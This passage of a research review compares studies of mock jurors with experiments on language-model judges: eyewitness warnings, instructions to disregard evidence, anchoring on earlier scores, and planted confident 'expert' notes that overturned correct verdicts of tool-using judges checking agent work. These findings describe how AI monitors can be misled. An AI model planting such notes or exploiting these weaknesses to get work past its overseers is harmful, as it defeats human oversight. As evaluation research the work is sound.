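| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% |

The detailed instructions made a large difference but did not solve the problem. The two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, did about as well without the examples and the list of situations, as long as the prompt still defined "conflicting" and told them not to reduce such cases to "refuted". The other two models did worse without the examples and the list.

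Xu reports in one passage that judges wrongly answered "conflicting" less often with the neutral prompt, but in another that they did so less often with the detailed one. The figures fit the first passage if they measure the change from the detailed prompt to the neutral one, as the other figures in the same table do. If so, the detailed prompt led to between 2 and 15 more wrong "conflicting" verdicts for every 100 claims with one-sided evidence.

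The added wrong "conflicting" verdicts could outweigh the benefit when real conflicts are rare. More than half of Xu's claims were labelled "conflicting", compared with 38 of 500 in the development set that supplied most of the others. If the detailed prompt changed verdicts at the rates seen with GPT-5.6 Terra, then in a set like the development set it would prevent about 13 one-sided verdicts and add about 38 wrong "conflicting" ones. It would be worth using only if wrongly taking a side were at least three times as bad as wrongly reporting a conflict.

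Xu showed the judges the same evidence in a new conversation and asked only whether it contained material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. The other two models failed a check of whether the question reliably measured recognition. These results do not prove that a model noticed the conflict while reaching its verdict, but they suggest that the judges often had the ability to recognise it and did not use it.

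Three of the four judges did better when they had to list the evidence on each side before deciding, but they still took a side on 18 to 39 per cent of the conflicting claims. The requirement also raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of wrong "conflicting" verdicts from 9 to 20 per cent. Requiring higher confidence would not have worked well either, because a threshold that removed most of these mistakes would also have removed many correct verdicts. The earlier panel's average confidence was 90 per cent when it wrongly took a side and 93 per cent when it rightly took one.

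All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may not be reliable. When two people independently reviewed 20 claims, there was no claim that both thought should count as conflicting. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings, including "refuted" for the claim about face masks. Xu also switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, so they might do better with more.

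Scottish juries could acquit a defendant by returning either "not guilty" or "not proven". The defendant went free in both cases, although "not proven" looked neutral between guilt and innocence. That verdict dates from a period in the late 1600s when juries decided only whether particular facts were proven. It survived after juries regained the power to decide guilt, but the law never defined it.

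In mock trials, offering both acquittals apparently raised the amount of proof jurors needed to convict, even though the two had the same effect. Curley and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Jackson and colleagues of ten studies with 1,778 mock jurors, who were about 10 per cent less likely to convict when they had three verdicts than when they had two. Some jurors who would otherwise have convicted may have seen "not proven" as a compromise. An overseer with a "not enough evidence" option could also use it as a compromise and report fewer harmful outputs. If the system releases outputs marked "not enough evidence", the option works like an acquittal, so the briefing needs to explain what happens after each verdict.

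Scotland has now abolished the third verdict, "not proven". The *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* became law in October 2025, and the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the date it ended for new criminal trials. Juries can still use it in cases where the court had read them the charges before that date, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025). The reform also raised the majority needed to convict from eight of the 15 jurors to ten. The mock trials suggest that removing "not proven" will make individual jurors more willing to convict, but the larger majority will make convictions harder to reach. Scotland's conviction rate will therefore not show the effect of either change on its own.

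## Can a warning about unreliable evidence improve how it is weighed?

A warning about unreliable evidence can easily make people doubt all evidence of that kind, including reliable evidence. But a few warnings have helped mock jurors tell strong evidence from weak, mainly by explaining why a problem matters and what it looks like in practice. Warnings also change the verdicts of language models, but there is little sign that the models weigh evidence better as a result.

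### How does better judgement differ from general doubt?

A warning about eyewitnesses can make jurors better at telling strong evidence from weak (the sensitivity effect), less willing to believe either (the scepticism effect), or both. The conviction rates below are invented. Suppose some mock jurors hear a witness who saw a robber up close in daylight, while others hear one who saw him briefly in the dark:

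| | Strong witness | Weak witness | Discrimination | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70% | 40% | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Warning causes scepticism | 47% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Warning causes sensitivity | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Warning causes both | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

An experiment with only the weak witness would find fewer convictions after every one of these warnings, so it could not tell them apart.

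Discrimination and criterion come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes (here, convict). Jurors who hear the same witness vary in how strong they think the evidence is. If these impressions follow a bell curve for each witness, discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong an impression a juror needs before convicting. It is zero if this threshold is halfway between the curves, and positive if it is higher.

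Both calculations start by converting each conviction rate into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50 per cent has a z-score of 0, 70 per cent has 0.52 and 40 per cent has −0.25. Discrimination is the strong witness's z-score minus the weak witness's, so without a warning it is 0.52 − (−0.25) = 0.77. The criterion is the average of the two z-scores with the sign reversed, or about −0.1.

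Differences in percentage points can mislead, especially near 0 or 100 per cent. When the warning only increases scepticism, the gap between the two witnesses shrinks from 30 points to 27, even though discrimination between them hardly changes.

The criterion should be set by the standard of proof. A warning that causes only scepticism works like a stricter standard that nobody has openly chosen, though it may still do some good. If 100 innocent defendants face the weak witness and 100 guilty ones face the strong witness, the sceptical jurors convict 20 fewer innocent people and 23 fewer guilty ones. Anyone who considers a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would count that as an improvement. With the sensitivity effect alone, jurors convict ten fewer innocent people and ten more guilty ones, so both kinds of error become less frequent.

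### What did the first eyewitness warnings do?

The most widely used eyewitness warning in the United States is the Telfaire instruction, according to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*. It comes from a 1972 appeal case. The text, which Leverick quotes in *Jury Instructions on Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, lists things for jurors to consider, such as the lighting, the distance and how long the witness saw the offender, but does not explain how much any of them matters. It also mentions "the strength of the identification", which critics think encourages jurors to treat a witness's confidence as a sign of accuracy.

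Edith Greene tested the instruction on students who watched the trial of someone accused of throwing a bottle in a bar and blinding a customer. In the strong version, a member of the bar staff had a clear view in good light. In the weak version, the bar was dim and something partly blocked her view. Without the instruction, 42 per cent of students convicted on the strong evidence and 3 per cent on the weak. With it, the rates were 6.5 and 3 per cent. The warning removed most of the convictions on the strong evidence, but could hardly reduce those on the weak evidence because so few students convicted on it anyway.

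Greene then rewrote the instruction in plainer language, added findings from research on memory and tested it on people who had come to court for jury service but had not sat on a trial. Those who heard it knew more about what makes eyewitnesses accurate. But 75 per cent of them acquitted when the eyewitness evidence was strong and 73 per cent when it was weak, compared with 22 and 42 per cent of people who heard no eyewitness instruction. Those who heard the new instruction were apparently worse at distinguishing strong evidence from weak, though the experiment had only 139 participants.

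Leverick objects that even the evidence Greene intended to be strong was weak. The witness said only that the defendant "might have done so", and nothing else linked him to the crime, so jurors had good reason to acquit in both versions. Leverick raises a similar problem with an experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, in which both the Telfaire instruction and a rewrite made jurors more sceptical. In that experiment, the strong case rested on one witness who saw a burglar for about 20 seconds, and the defendant had an alibi.

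This is a fair defence of the jurors' verdicts, but it does not show that the instructions helped them weigh the evidence. About a quarter of Greene's jurors still convicted after the rewritten instruction, so they could have convicted more often when the witness had a clear view.

Other early results are hard to interpret. Cutler, Dexter and Penrod found a small sensitivity effect among 144 students, but it was not statistically significant. Katzev and Wishart found that jurors who heard a warning were more likely to acquit before deliberation, but they used only one version of the evidence, so they could not have detected sensitivity.

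Unusually, Martire and Kemp compared jurors' beliefs with the truth. Some participants watched a film of a robbery, tried to pick the robber out of a line-up and then gave evidence. Others acted as jurors and decided whether to believe them. The jurors were right 63.6 per cent of the time, and a judge's instruction made no significant difference. But jurors could judge the witnesses only by their behaviour and confidence, because all of them had watched the same film. A warning about bad lighting, for example, could not help jurors choose between them.

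### Did New Jersey's detailed instruction work better?

In 2012, New Jersey's courts introduced a much longer eyewitness instruction that explains more of the science. It describes how memory differs from a video recording and covers factors such as stress, distance, disguises and how police ran the line-up. For example, a line-up should have at least six people or photos, and an officer who knows which one is the suspect may reveal this to the witness.

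Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested the New Jersey instruction on 335 people online. They watched a video of about 35 minutes in which a man stood trial for robbing and murdering a shop cashier. The case depended on a witness who had picked him out from photographs. The researchers edited the video to change ten details of how the police had questioned her and run the line-up. In the version with strong identification evidence, the officer did not know who the suspect was and showed her eight photos. In the weak version, the officer knew, showed her five and afterwards gave her feedback confirming her choice.

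Half the participants heard the New Jersey instruction, and the rest heard a shorter one modelled on Florida's. They then gave individual verdicts:

| | Strong identification | Weak identification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 26% guilty | 23% guilty |
| New Jersey instruction | 12% guilty | 9% guilty |

The New Jersey instruction more than halved convictions, and did so about equally for strong and weak evidence. More surprisingly, jurors who heard the standard instruction also hardly distinguished between the strong and weak versions, which differed in ten aspects of police procedure. The New Jersey instruction pointed out several of these differences, but they still barely affected verdicts.

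The experiment clearly shows a fall in convictions, but it is weaker evidence that the instruction had no effect on people's sensitivity to the strength of the evidence. Only about 17 of the 163 people who heard the instruction convicted, so a difference in conviction rates between strong and weak evidence would have been hard to detect. Sensitivity can be measured by dividing the odds of conviction on the strong evidence by the odds on the weak evidence. Judging by the reported standard error, this ratio could have been anywhere from a third to four times as large with the New Jersey instruction as with the standard one.

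Asking jurors would not have revealed the problem. On a six-point scale, both groups rated their understanding of the instructions at about 5.5.

### Can reasons and examples make jurors more discriminating?

Papailiou and colleagues describe a more successful experiment, in which Pawlenko and colleagues gave 293 students a written murder case. Some of the students first went through 24 slides explaining what affects the reliability of an eyewitness. Among students given standard instructions, about 30 per cent convicted whether the evidence was strong or weak. Among those shown the slides, 55 per cent convicted on the strong evidence and 16 per cent on the weak. Scepticism about eyewitnesses could not have caused the rise in convictions on the strong evidence.

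A judge is unlikely to present 24 slides, but a short explanation may also help. *Evaluating witness testimony* reports an experiment with 411 British adults, using a simplified version of a real murder case in which an appeal court had quashed the conviction. In the weak version, one witness named the defendant only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other named him only after hearing his name from the first. All eight memory researchers who read this version would have acquitted. In the strong version, both witnesses identified him immediately and independently.

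Some participants first read a basic direction containing warnings, for example that an honest, convinced witness can be wrong. Others read a "training" direction that covered similar points by describing experiments in which people had formed false memories and explaining how this could happen. A third group read neither. Without a direction, 72.1 per cent convicted on the strong evidence and 41.2 per cent on the weak. The training direction cut convictions on the weak evidence to 23.5 per cent but barely changed those on the strong evidence, at 73.3 per cent. The basic direction did not significantly change verdicts.

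The training direction also changed what people knew about memory. After hearing it, 71 per cent agreed that witnesses sometimes identify someone they have seen in another situation, compared with 49 per cent of those given no direction.

The rates from these experiments can be converted into the two signal-detection measures:

| Experiment and instruction | Strong | Weak | Discrimination | Criterion |
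|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene, students: none | 42% | 3% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Greene, students: Telfaire | 6.5% | 3% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Greene, people on jury service: none | 78% | 58% | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Greene, people on jury service: rewritten | 25% | 27% | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Papailiou: standard | 26% | 23% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Papailiou: New Jersey | 12% | 9% | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Pawlenko: standard | about 30% | about 30% | 0 | 0.5 |
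| Pawlenko: slides | 55% | 16% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| *Evaluating witness testimony*: none | 72% | 41% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| *Evaluating witness testimony*: training | 73% | 24% | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The trials differed between experiments, so only rows within the same experiment are comparable. Greene's two instructions and New Jersey's mainly made jurors harder to convince, and Greene's also made them worse at telling strong evidence from weak. The slides and the training direction made jurors better at telling strong evidence from weak and had much less effect on how hard they were to convince.

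The evidence for the training direction is only suggestive. The difference between its effects on strong and weak evidence narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.096). The direction's examples also closely matched the weak case, since they concerned memories distorted by information from after the event. Jurors might do less well if they had to recognise a different problem.

Even so, a warning about the specific problem may be what a court needs. Leverick describes an experiment by Paterson and colleagues on a dangerous driving trial with two witnesses. One mentioned the driver's phone to police only after talking to the other. Some of the 80 students received only a general warning about eyewitnesses, while others also received one about how witnesses can influence each other's memories. The specific warning lowered belief in the witness who had changed her account but not in the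 consistent one. It did not change beliefs about whether the driver was guilty.

Research on rape trials also suggests that it helps to connect general information to a concrete case. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making* (Hudspith, Wager and colleagues, 2024) reviewed eight studies that gave mock jurors information to correct false beliefs about rape, with mixed results overall. In two of the experiments, an expert's information led to more guilty verdicts when the expert also applied it to a hypothetical scenario. But a higher conviction rate doesn't prove that jurors became better at judging complainants, any more than a lower one would, because they may simply have become more willing to believe them.

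### Why might a list of risks make people doubt everything?

Almost every eyewitness account has some weakness. Most people who see a violent crime are under stress, and few get a long look at the offender in perfect light. If jurors treat each weakness on a judge's list as a reason for doubt, they will doubt reliable witnesses as well as unreliable ones. To tell them apart, jurors need to know how serious each weakness is. New Jersey's instruction warns that high stress can make an identification less accurate, but it doesn't specify how high the stress has to be. A juror who is unsure may discount the witness to be safe.

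Papailiou and colleagues consider this only a partial explanation, because several of the differences in their trial were easy to check. For example, jurors could count the photos (five or eight) and compare the number with the recommended minimum of six.

Jurors may also take the warning as a hint. When a judge spends a long time on the dangers of eyewitness evidence, jurors may infer that the judge thinks this particular witness is unreliable. If they trust the judge, they can then reject the testimony without working through the factors. Papailiou and colleagues support this idea with research in which experts who testified for one side made jurors more sensitive, while a court-appointed expert made them more sceptical but not more sensitive. Jurors may examine claims more carefully when they come from a partisan than from a neutral authority.

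The judge's authority alone doesn't explain the general doubt, because participants also read the training direction as coming from a judge, and it didn't have that effect. The training direction gave examples of how a particular kind of mistake happens, which the New Jersey instruction mostly lacked. *Sensitizing Jurors to Eyewitness Confidence Using "Reason-Based" Judicial Instructions* (Garrett, Crozier and colleagues, 2023) studied a more focused approach, in which the judge briefly explains why jurors should discount how confident a witness seems in court and look instead at how confident the witness was at the police line-up. This gives jurors a comparison that can count for a witness as well as against.

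The length of the instruction may matter too. The New Jersey instruction took about 15 minutes to read and the standard one about five. The longer warning takes up a much larger share of a 35-minute trial than it would of a 25-hour one. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning's length from that of its content. Researchers could do so by comparing the New Jersey text with an equally long instruction that describes good identification procedures as fully as bad ones.

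Papailiou and colleagues also suggest, as a practical alternative, that judges leave out the warning about line-ups when the police followed the best procedures. Convictions could then fall mainly in weak cases, even if the warning only made jurors more sceptical. But this relies on the judge to separate good evidence from bad, and jurors might treat the warning as the judge's opinion of the witness.

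### Does a critical report help a model judge forensic evidence?

Language models are convenient subjects for this kind of experiment because researchers can give the same case to a model thousands of times. *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that Garrett, Scurich and Crozier had run on people. In the case, a masked man fired a shot while trying to rob a shop. Two days later, police stopped the defendant's car and found a gun, which a firearms examiner compared with the bullet from the shop.

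The examiner's conclusion came in seven versions, from "inconclusive" to a confident match, stated in US Department of Justice wording. Half the runs included a cross-examination that attacked the examiner's methods. Half of the runs with a cross-examination, and half of those without, included material from a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which criticised firearms analysis for its lack of scientific testing. Each combination had 200 runs, for a total of 5,600.

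GPT-4o convicted in 9.4 per cent of the runs, compared with 50.4 per cent of people in the original experiment. Pompedda and colleagues suggest that the model applied more formal standards to the evidence. But the average is misleading, because three-quarters of the runs included the report, the cross-examination or both. At least 520 of the 525 convictions came from the 1,400 runs that included neither. The conviction rate in those runs was 37 per cent, and it depended heavily on the examiner's wording:

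| Examiner's conclusion | GPT-4o without criticism | GPT-4o with the report | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Gun "cannot be excluded" | 0.5% | 0% | 39% |
| Markings in "complete agreement" | 24% | 0% | 55% |
| Match "more likely than not" | 38% | 0% | 60% |
| Simple identification | 49% | 0% | 61% |
| Match to a "ballistic certainty" | 73% | 0.3% | 55% |
| Department of Justice wording | 76% | 0% | 62% |

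For the two most confident conclusions, GPT-4o convicted more often than people did. The human figures include trials with cross-examination, but people hardly responded to it in the original experiment. Either kind of criticism eliminated almost all of GPT-4o's convictions.

With the report, GPT-4o convicted in one of 2,800 runs, so the verdicts cannot show whether it still distinguished between stronger and weaker conclusions. Its estimates of the probability that the defendant fired the gun are slightly more informative. The report lowered them for all seven conclusions, including "inconclusive". This looks like general doubt, since an inconclusive result does not claim a match, and a report about false matches gives little reason to lower that estimate. Cross-examination lowered the other estimates but raised the one for "inconclusive". That makes more sense, because a finding from an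 unreliable examiner should count for less whether it favors the prosecution or the defense.

The experiment could not properly test for a sensitivity effect because the firearms evidence had no strong version: every match came from the same examiner using the same criticised method. A better test would also include an examiner who had scored well in independent accuracy tests, and check whether GPT-4o with the report gave that examiner's evidence more weight.

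It is also possible that GPT-4o was right to acquit. According to the report, the only well-designed study of firearms examiners found that the false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 46. Suppose ten guns are equally likely to have fired the bullet, and the examiner never misses a true match. At that rate, a reported match makes it about 84 per cent likely that the matched gun fired the bullet, which is strong evidence but below the 91 per cent threshold that Blackstone's ratio implies. Unlike a general warning, one that states the error rate lets a judge work out how much to discount the evidence.

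The prompt with the report also gave the model the role of an "expert juror" rather than a juror, which could have made it more critical. The researchers also asked it 90 true/false questions about the report. It got 93 per cent right with the report and 56 per cent without, so it could clearly find the relevant facts. Greene's jurors also learned the relevant facts without becoming more discriminating.

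### What happened when researchers warned judges about an incomplete record?

A more recent experiment did include both good and bad items. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested model judges that check whether an answer cites a document still in force. The documents were internet technical standards, whose publisher records when one standard replaces another.

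Each judge saw 48 answers that wrongly cited a replaced standard and 48 that correctly cited an older standard which a newer one had updated but not replaced. The researchers supplied the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, after removing sentences that gave the answer away. In some runs they added a line from a record of replacements. They had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it wrongly showed the old standard as "in force" for 24 of the 48 wrong citations. They also tried adding a true warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements.

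The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught, and how many of the 48 correct citations it wrongly flagged:

| Judge | Caught: texts only | Caught: with record | Caught: with warning | False alarms: texts only | False alarms: with record | False alarms: with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
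| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The faulty record made all the judges miss errors they could catch from the texts alone. With the warning, three judges caught nearly all of these errors again, although the change for Claude Opus 4.5 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the warning also brought back most or all of their false alarms. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, helped much less. Labelling the record as an unverified note worked almost as well as the warning.

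Shah and colleagues conclude that the warned judges went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record. They argue that the record was right about the correctly cited standards, so a judge that weighed both sources would have had no reason to flag more of them. But a judge could not have known that the record was right about those standards, because it showed "in force" both for them and for the 24 with missing replacements.

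In this test, the record showed "in force" for all the standards that were still valid and for half of those that were not, so that entry should have halved the odds that a standard was out of date. A judge who knew this would raise somewhat fewer false alarms than one who saw only the texts, but would still raise some. The warned judges did not know how much of the record was missing, but three of them came fairly close to this pattern.

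The judges also kept using the record where it was reliable. For the other 24 outdated citations, the record correctly showed a replacement, and all four judges caught every one after the warning. With the texts alone, they had caught between 18 and 23. So the warning made most of the judges distrust the record when it listed no replacement, but they still trusted the replacements it did list. This is closer to a sensitivity effect than to general doubt. The distinction may have been easy to make, though, because the texts usually pointed to the same answer as a listed replacement.

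Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how often the record is wrong. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the warning raised the detection rate for these outdated citations by 88 percentage points and the false alarm rate for correct citations by about 13 points. If a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the warning is worthwhile when there is at least one outdated citation with a missing record for every seven correct citations of this kind. With one for every hundred, it would add about 14 false alarms for each extra error caught.

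These figures come from one wording of the warning and a small set of technical standards. Some of the false alarms are debatable, because a few of the newer standards introduced a new version of a protocol, which a reader might reasonably prefer to cite.

### When is a warning likely to help?

A warning can change how much someone trusts a source without giving them another way to decide. The judges in the document experiment could compare two texts when they stopped trusting the record. GPT-4o had almost no evidence except the examiner's testimony, so when it stopped relying on that testimony, acquittal was the obvious result. Useful information is not always enough, however, since the jurors in the New Jersey experiment heard exactly how the police had run the line-up and hardly used that information.

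This comparison between people and models is tentative because no experiment described here tested a model the way the eyewitness studies tested people, with a warning about testimony and both strong and weak versions of that testimony. Most of the mock jurors also decided alone or deliberated only briefly, and a real jury might have noticed that a warning did not apply to the witness it heard.

Some experiments may also have missed real sensitivity effects because nearly all the answers were the same. Answers from Greene's students and GPT-4o clustered at the bottom of the scale, but they can also cluster at the top. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) tested different versions of a firearms case on 569 people, and most rated the evidence as highly reliable, credible and scientific whichever version they read. If people already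 give weak evidence nearly the highest rating, they have little room to rate strong evidence higher.

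## Can people and models ignore what they are told to ignore?

People and models can rarely ignore relevant information completely when told to. Jurors come closest when they have reason to think the information is worthless. Model judges often give weight to earlier scores and reviewers' notes even after a warning, although they seem better than people at ignoring emotional appeals. Hiding the information works more reliably than a warning, but it also removes any useful corrections.

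### Why do courts ask jurors to disregard evidence?

Eyewitness warnings concern evidence that jurors are allowed to use. But jurors sometimes also hear inadmissible evidence, for example when a witness blurts it out. The judge may then tell them to ignore it, which Sklansky (2013) calls an "instruction to disregard".

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) distinguishes two reasons for excluding relevant evidence. Some of it would confuse or mislead jurors. Other evidence could help them find the truth, but courts exclude it to protect something else, such as confidential conversations between lawyers and clients. In the second case, jurors who obey an instruction to ignore the evidence may reach a less accurate verdict.

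Appeal courts repeatedly accept an instruction to disregard inadmissible evidence as a sufficient safeguard, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*. But the American judge Learned Hand called a similar instruction a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers, and another American judge, Robert Jackson, called the belief that instructions could undo the harm "unmitigated fiction".

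### Why is it hard to disregard something?

Some jurors don't want to disregard the evidence. If they believe a confession, they may convict no matter how the police obtained it. Being told what to think can also make people resist, which psychologists call reactance.

Even when jurors want to obey, checking that they are not thinking about something brings it back to mind. In one experiment that Wistrich and colleagues describe, students told not to think of a white bear reported thinking of one more than once a minute.

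Evidence can also influence jurors after they stop thinking about it, because they have already used it to interpret everything else. In an experiment by Golding and Hauselt, students rated how nice a teaching assistant was on a ten-point scale. The average was 9.33 among students who had heard no gossip about her and 6.58 among those who had heard unpleasant gossip. When the person who passed on the gossip told students to disregard it because she shouldn't have mentioned it, the average was 6.71. When she said she had been thinking of someone else, it was 8.09. The correction undid a little over half of the gossip's effect, while the request to disregard it undid about 5 per cent.

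### Does giving jurors a reason help?

Kassin and Sommers found an even larger difference between reasons in a mock murder trial. The other evidence was weak, but in three of the four versions students also learned that the defendant had made incriminating statements in a recorded phone call:

| What happened to the recording | Students who convicted |
|---|---|
| Students never heard about it | 24% |
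| The judge admitted it | 79% |
| The judge excluded it because police had no warrant | 55% |
| The judge excluded it because it was inaudible | 24% |

Students apparently ignored the recording when they had reason to doubt what was on it. When the only problem was a missing warrant, the instruction removed less than half of the recording's effect. These students may have understood the instruction but been unwilling to acquit someone they thought was guilty.

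An instruction to disregard evidence can backfire. In an experiment from the 1950s, thirty mock juries heard a case about a car accident. Juries that learned the driver had no insurance awarded an average of $33,000, and those that learned he was insured awarded $37,000. When the judge told juries to disregard the fact that he was insured, the average was $46,000. The objection to the insurance evidence may have drawn attention to it. But each group had only about ten juries, so a few large awards could account for much of the difference.

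Later experiments disagreed about whether instructions to disregard evidence help, do nothing or backfire. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after the instruction. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes its description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally.

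This fits the phone call results, but it doesn't much help a court that has to exclude accurate evidence, because a judge cannot honestly tell jurors that a clear recording is unreliable just because police had no warrant.

### Do people notice the instruction?

An instruction cannot work if people don't take it in. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues, 2024), 339 people read a transcript of a sexual assault trial and then a fictional jury discussion of it. The jurors in the discussion got four details wrong, all favouring the same side. For example, they said the woman had reported the assault after a day, or after two months, when she had reported it after one month.

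About half of the participants had first read an instruction in which the judge warned that other jurors might misremember the evidence and distort the participants' own memories, and asked them to correct such errors. When they later summarised the judge's instructions, only 11 people (6.5 per cent) mentioned this one. When asked directly, 74.7 per cent said the judge had given such a warning, but so did 36.1 per cent of people who had not received it.

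The instruction did not affect people's memories or decisions, but the false details did. The odds of a guilty verdict were about three times as high after errors that favoured the prosecution as after errors that favoured the defence. Participants could only read the discussion, so they could not correct the other jurors as instructed. The summaries may also understate what participants remembered, because people who summarise several instructions naturally leave some out.

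### Are professional judges better at it?

Evidence that judges are supposed to ignore can still influence them, although courts often assume that judges can ignore evidence that jurors can't. Wistrich and colleagues gave trial judges seven fictional cases, with and without information they were not supposed to use. The information influenced judges in five of the seven, including cases about a settlement demand, a confidential conversation with a lawyer and the sexual history of an alleged rape victim. Some judges had just ruled the information inadmissible.

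Judges did better in the other two cases. They ignored a statement that police had obtained in violation of the defendant's right to a lawyer. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (bauersteven, 2011), a law blog post, reports that 20.7 per cent of judges who knew about the statement convicted, compared with 17.7 per cent of those who didn't, which was not a significant difference. Judges also disregarded what a search had found when deciding whether there had been enough evidence to justify the search.

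Both successes involved constitutional rights. Judges may take these rules more seriously than mock jurors take a missing warrant, or may have more practice with them. The experiments don't establish which explanation is right, but they show that legal training alone does not make people good at disregarding information.

### Do model judges ignore earlier scores?

A model judge often receives a previous judge's decision, for example when a system revises a rejected answer and resubmits it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the new score. The researchers chose 20 answers of moderate to good quality and had eight models score them from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt described the answer as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from the range below the pass mark of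 4.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw an earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. The share of answers that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 with GPT-4.1. All 185,271 valid responses concerned the same 20 answers, so the effect could be quite different for other material.

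The models were not told that the earlier scores were random, and a real reviewer's score would be some evidence of quality. But a judge using earlier scores as evidence should react more strongly to a 1 than to a 3.9. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4, almost regardless of the earlier score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then added a warning to disregard earlier scores and anything else about previous attempts, and tested it with GPT-4.1 on a single summary. With the warning, GPT-4.1 no longer gave lower scores when the earlier score was lower. But seeing an earlier score still lowered the summary's average score by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for step-by-step analysis instead of giving the warning increased the drop to 0.63 points.

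The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 had to label messages as compliant, drifting away from the rules or prohibited. The test used 219 marketing messages that people had classified as drifting or prohibited. Without the warning, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label from a supposed earlier check lowered its accuracy from 76 to 68 per cent. With the warning, its accuracy was 74 per cent whether or not it saw the wrong label. Among messages it had classified correctly on its own, it switched to the wrong label in 10.2 per cent of cases without the warning and 4.3 per cent with it.

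These two tests show that a developer should test a warning on the task it will be used for. They can't establish that warnings work for labels but not for scores, because one of the tests used only a single text.

### Can a judge with tools resist a false note?

A judge that can check the facts for itself might be harder to mislead. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with four models that judged whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as fixing software or reorganising files. The judges could read a record of the agent's work, run code and inspect the results. The researchers added a note in which a supposed expert confidently gave the opposite of the verdict the judge had reached without the note.

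When the judge's original verdict was right, the note overturned it in up to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. In one case, the agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and met the requirements, but still failed the agent because the expert had said it had not succeeded. Even a hesitant note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

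Brown and colleagues used other models to classify these mistakes. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the two Claude judges' mistakes were like the database case, in which the judge found the right answer and then deferred to the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped checking too early or invented a reason to agree.

The Claude judges were also more likely to give in when they had investigated longer. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling such judges to look harder would not solve the problem. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence because difficult cases could lead to both longer investigations and more mistakes.

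The researchers also varied the note given to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to identify the types of error in failed work. The judge reported far more errors of a given type when the note stated that they were present than when it instructed the judge to check for them. Notes had a larger effect when they were worded confidently rather than tentatively, and when they were attributed to an expert rather than an earlier model judge. A note that named a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

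The note influenced the judges most when it was in the system prompt, which contains their general instructions, or in a message at the end. It had roughly half as much influence when the researchers put it in the record of the agent's work. The judges may have treated the note as part of the task when it was in their instructions, and as a claim to assess when it was in the record.

False notes could also help, by contradicting a judge that was wrong. Brown and colleagues measured both effects when they tested four safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

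| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance based on the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning prevented the most harm, but it also prevented most of the corrections. Only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, which means many of the ones it prevented would have been lucky. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so a general warning might work less well.

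### Are models better at ignoring sympathy?

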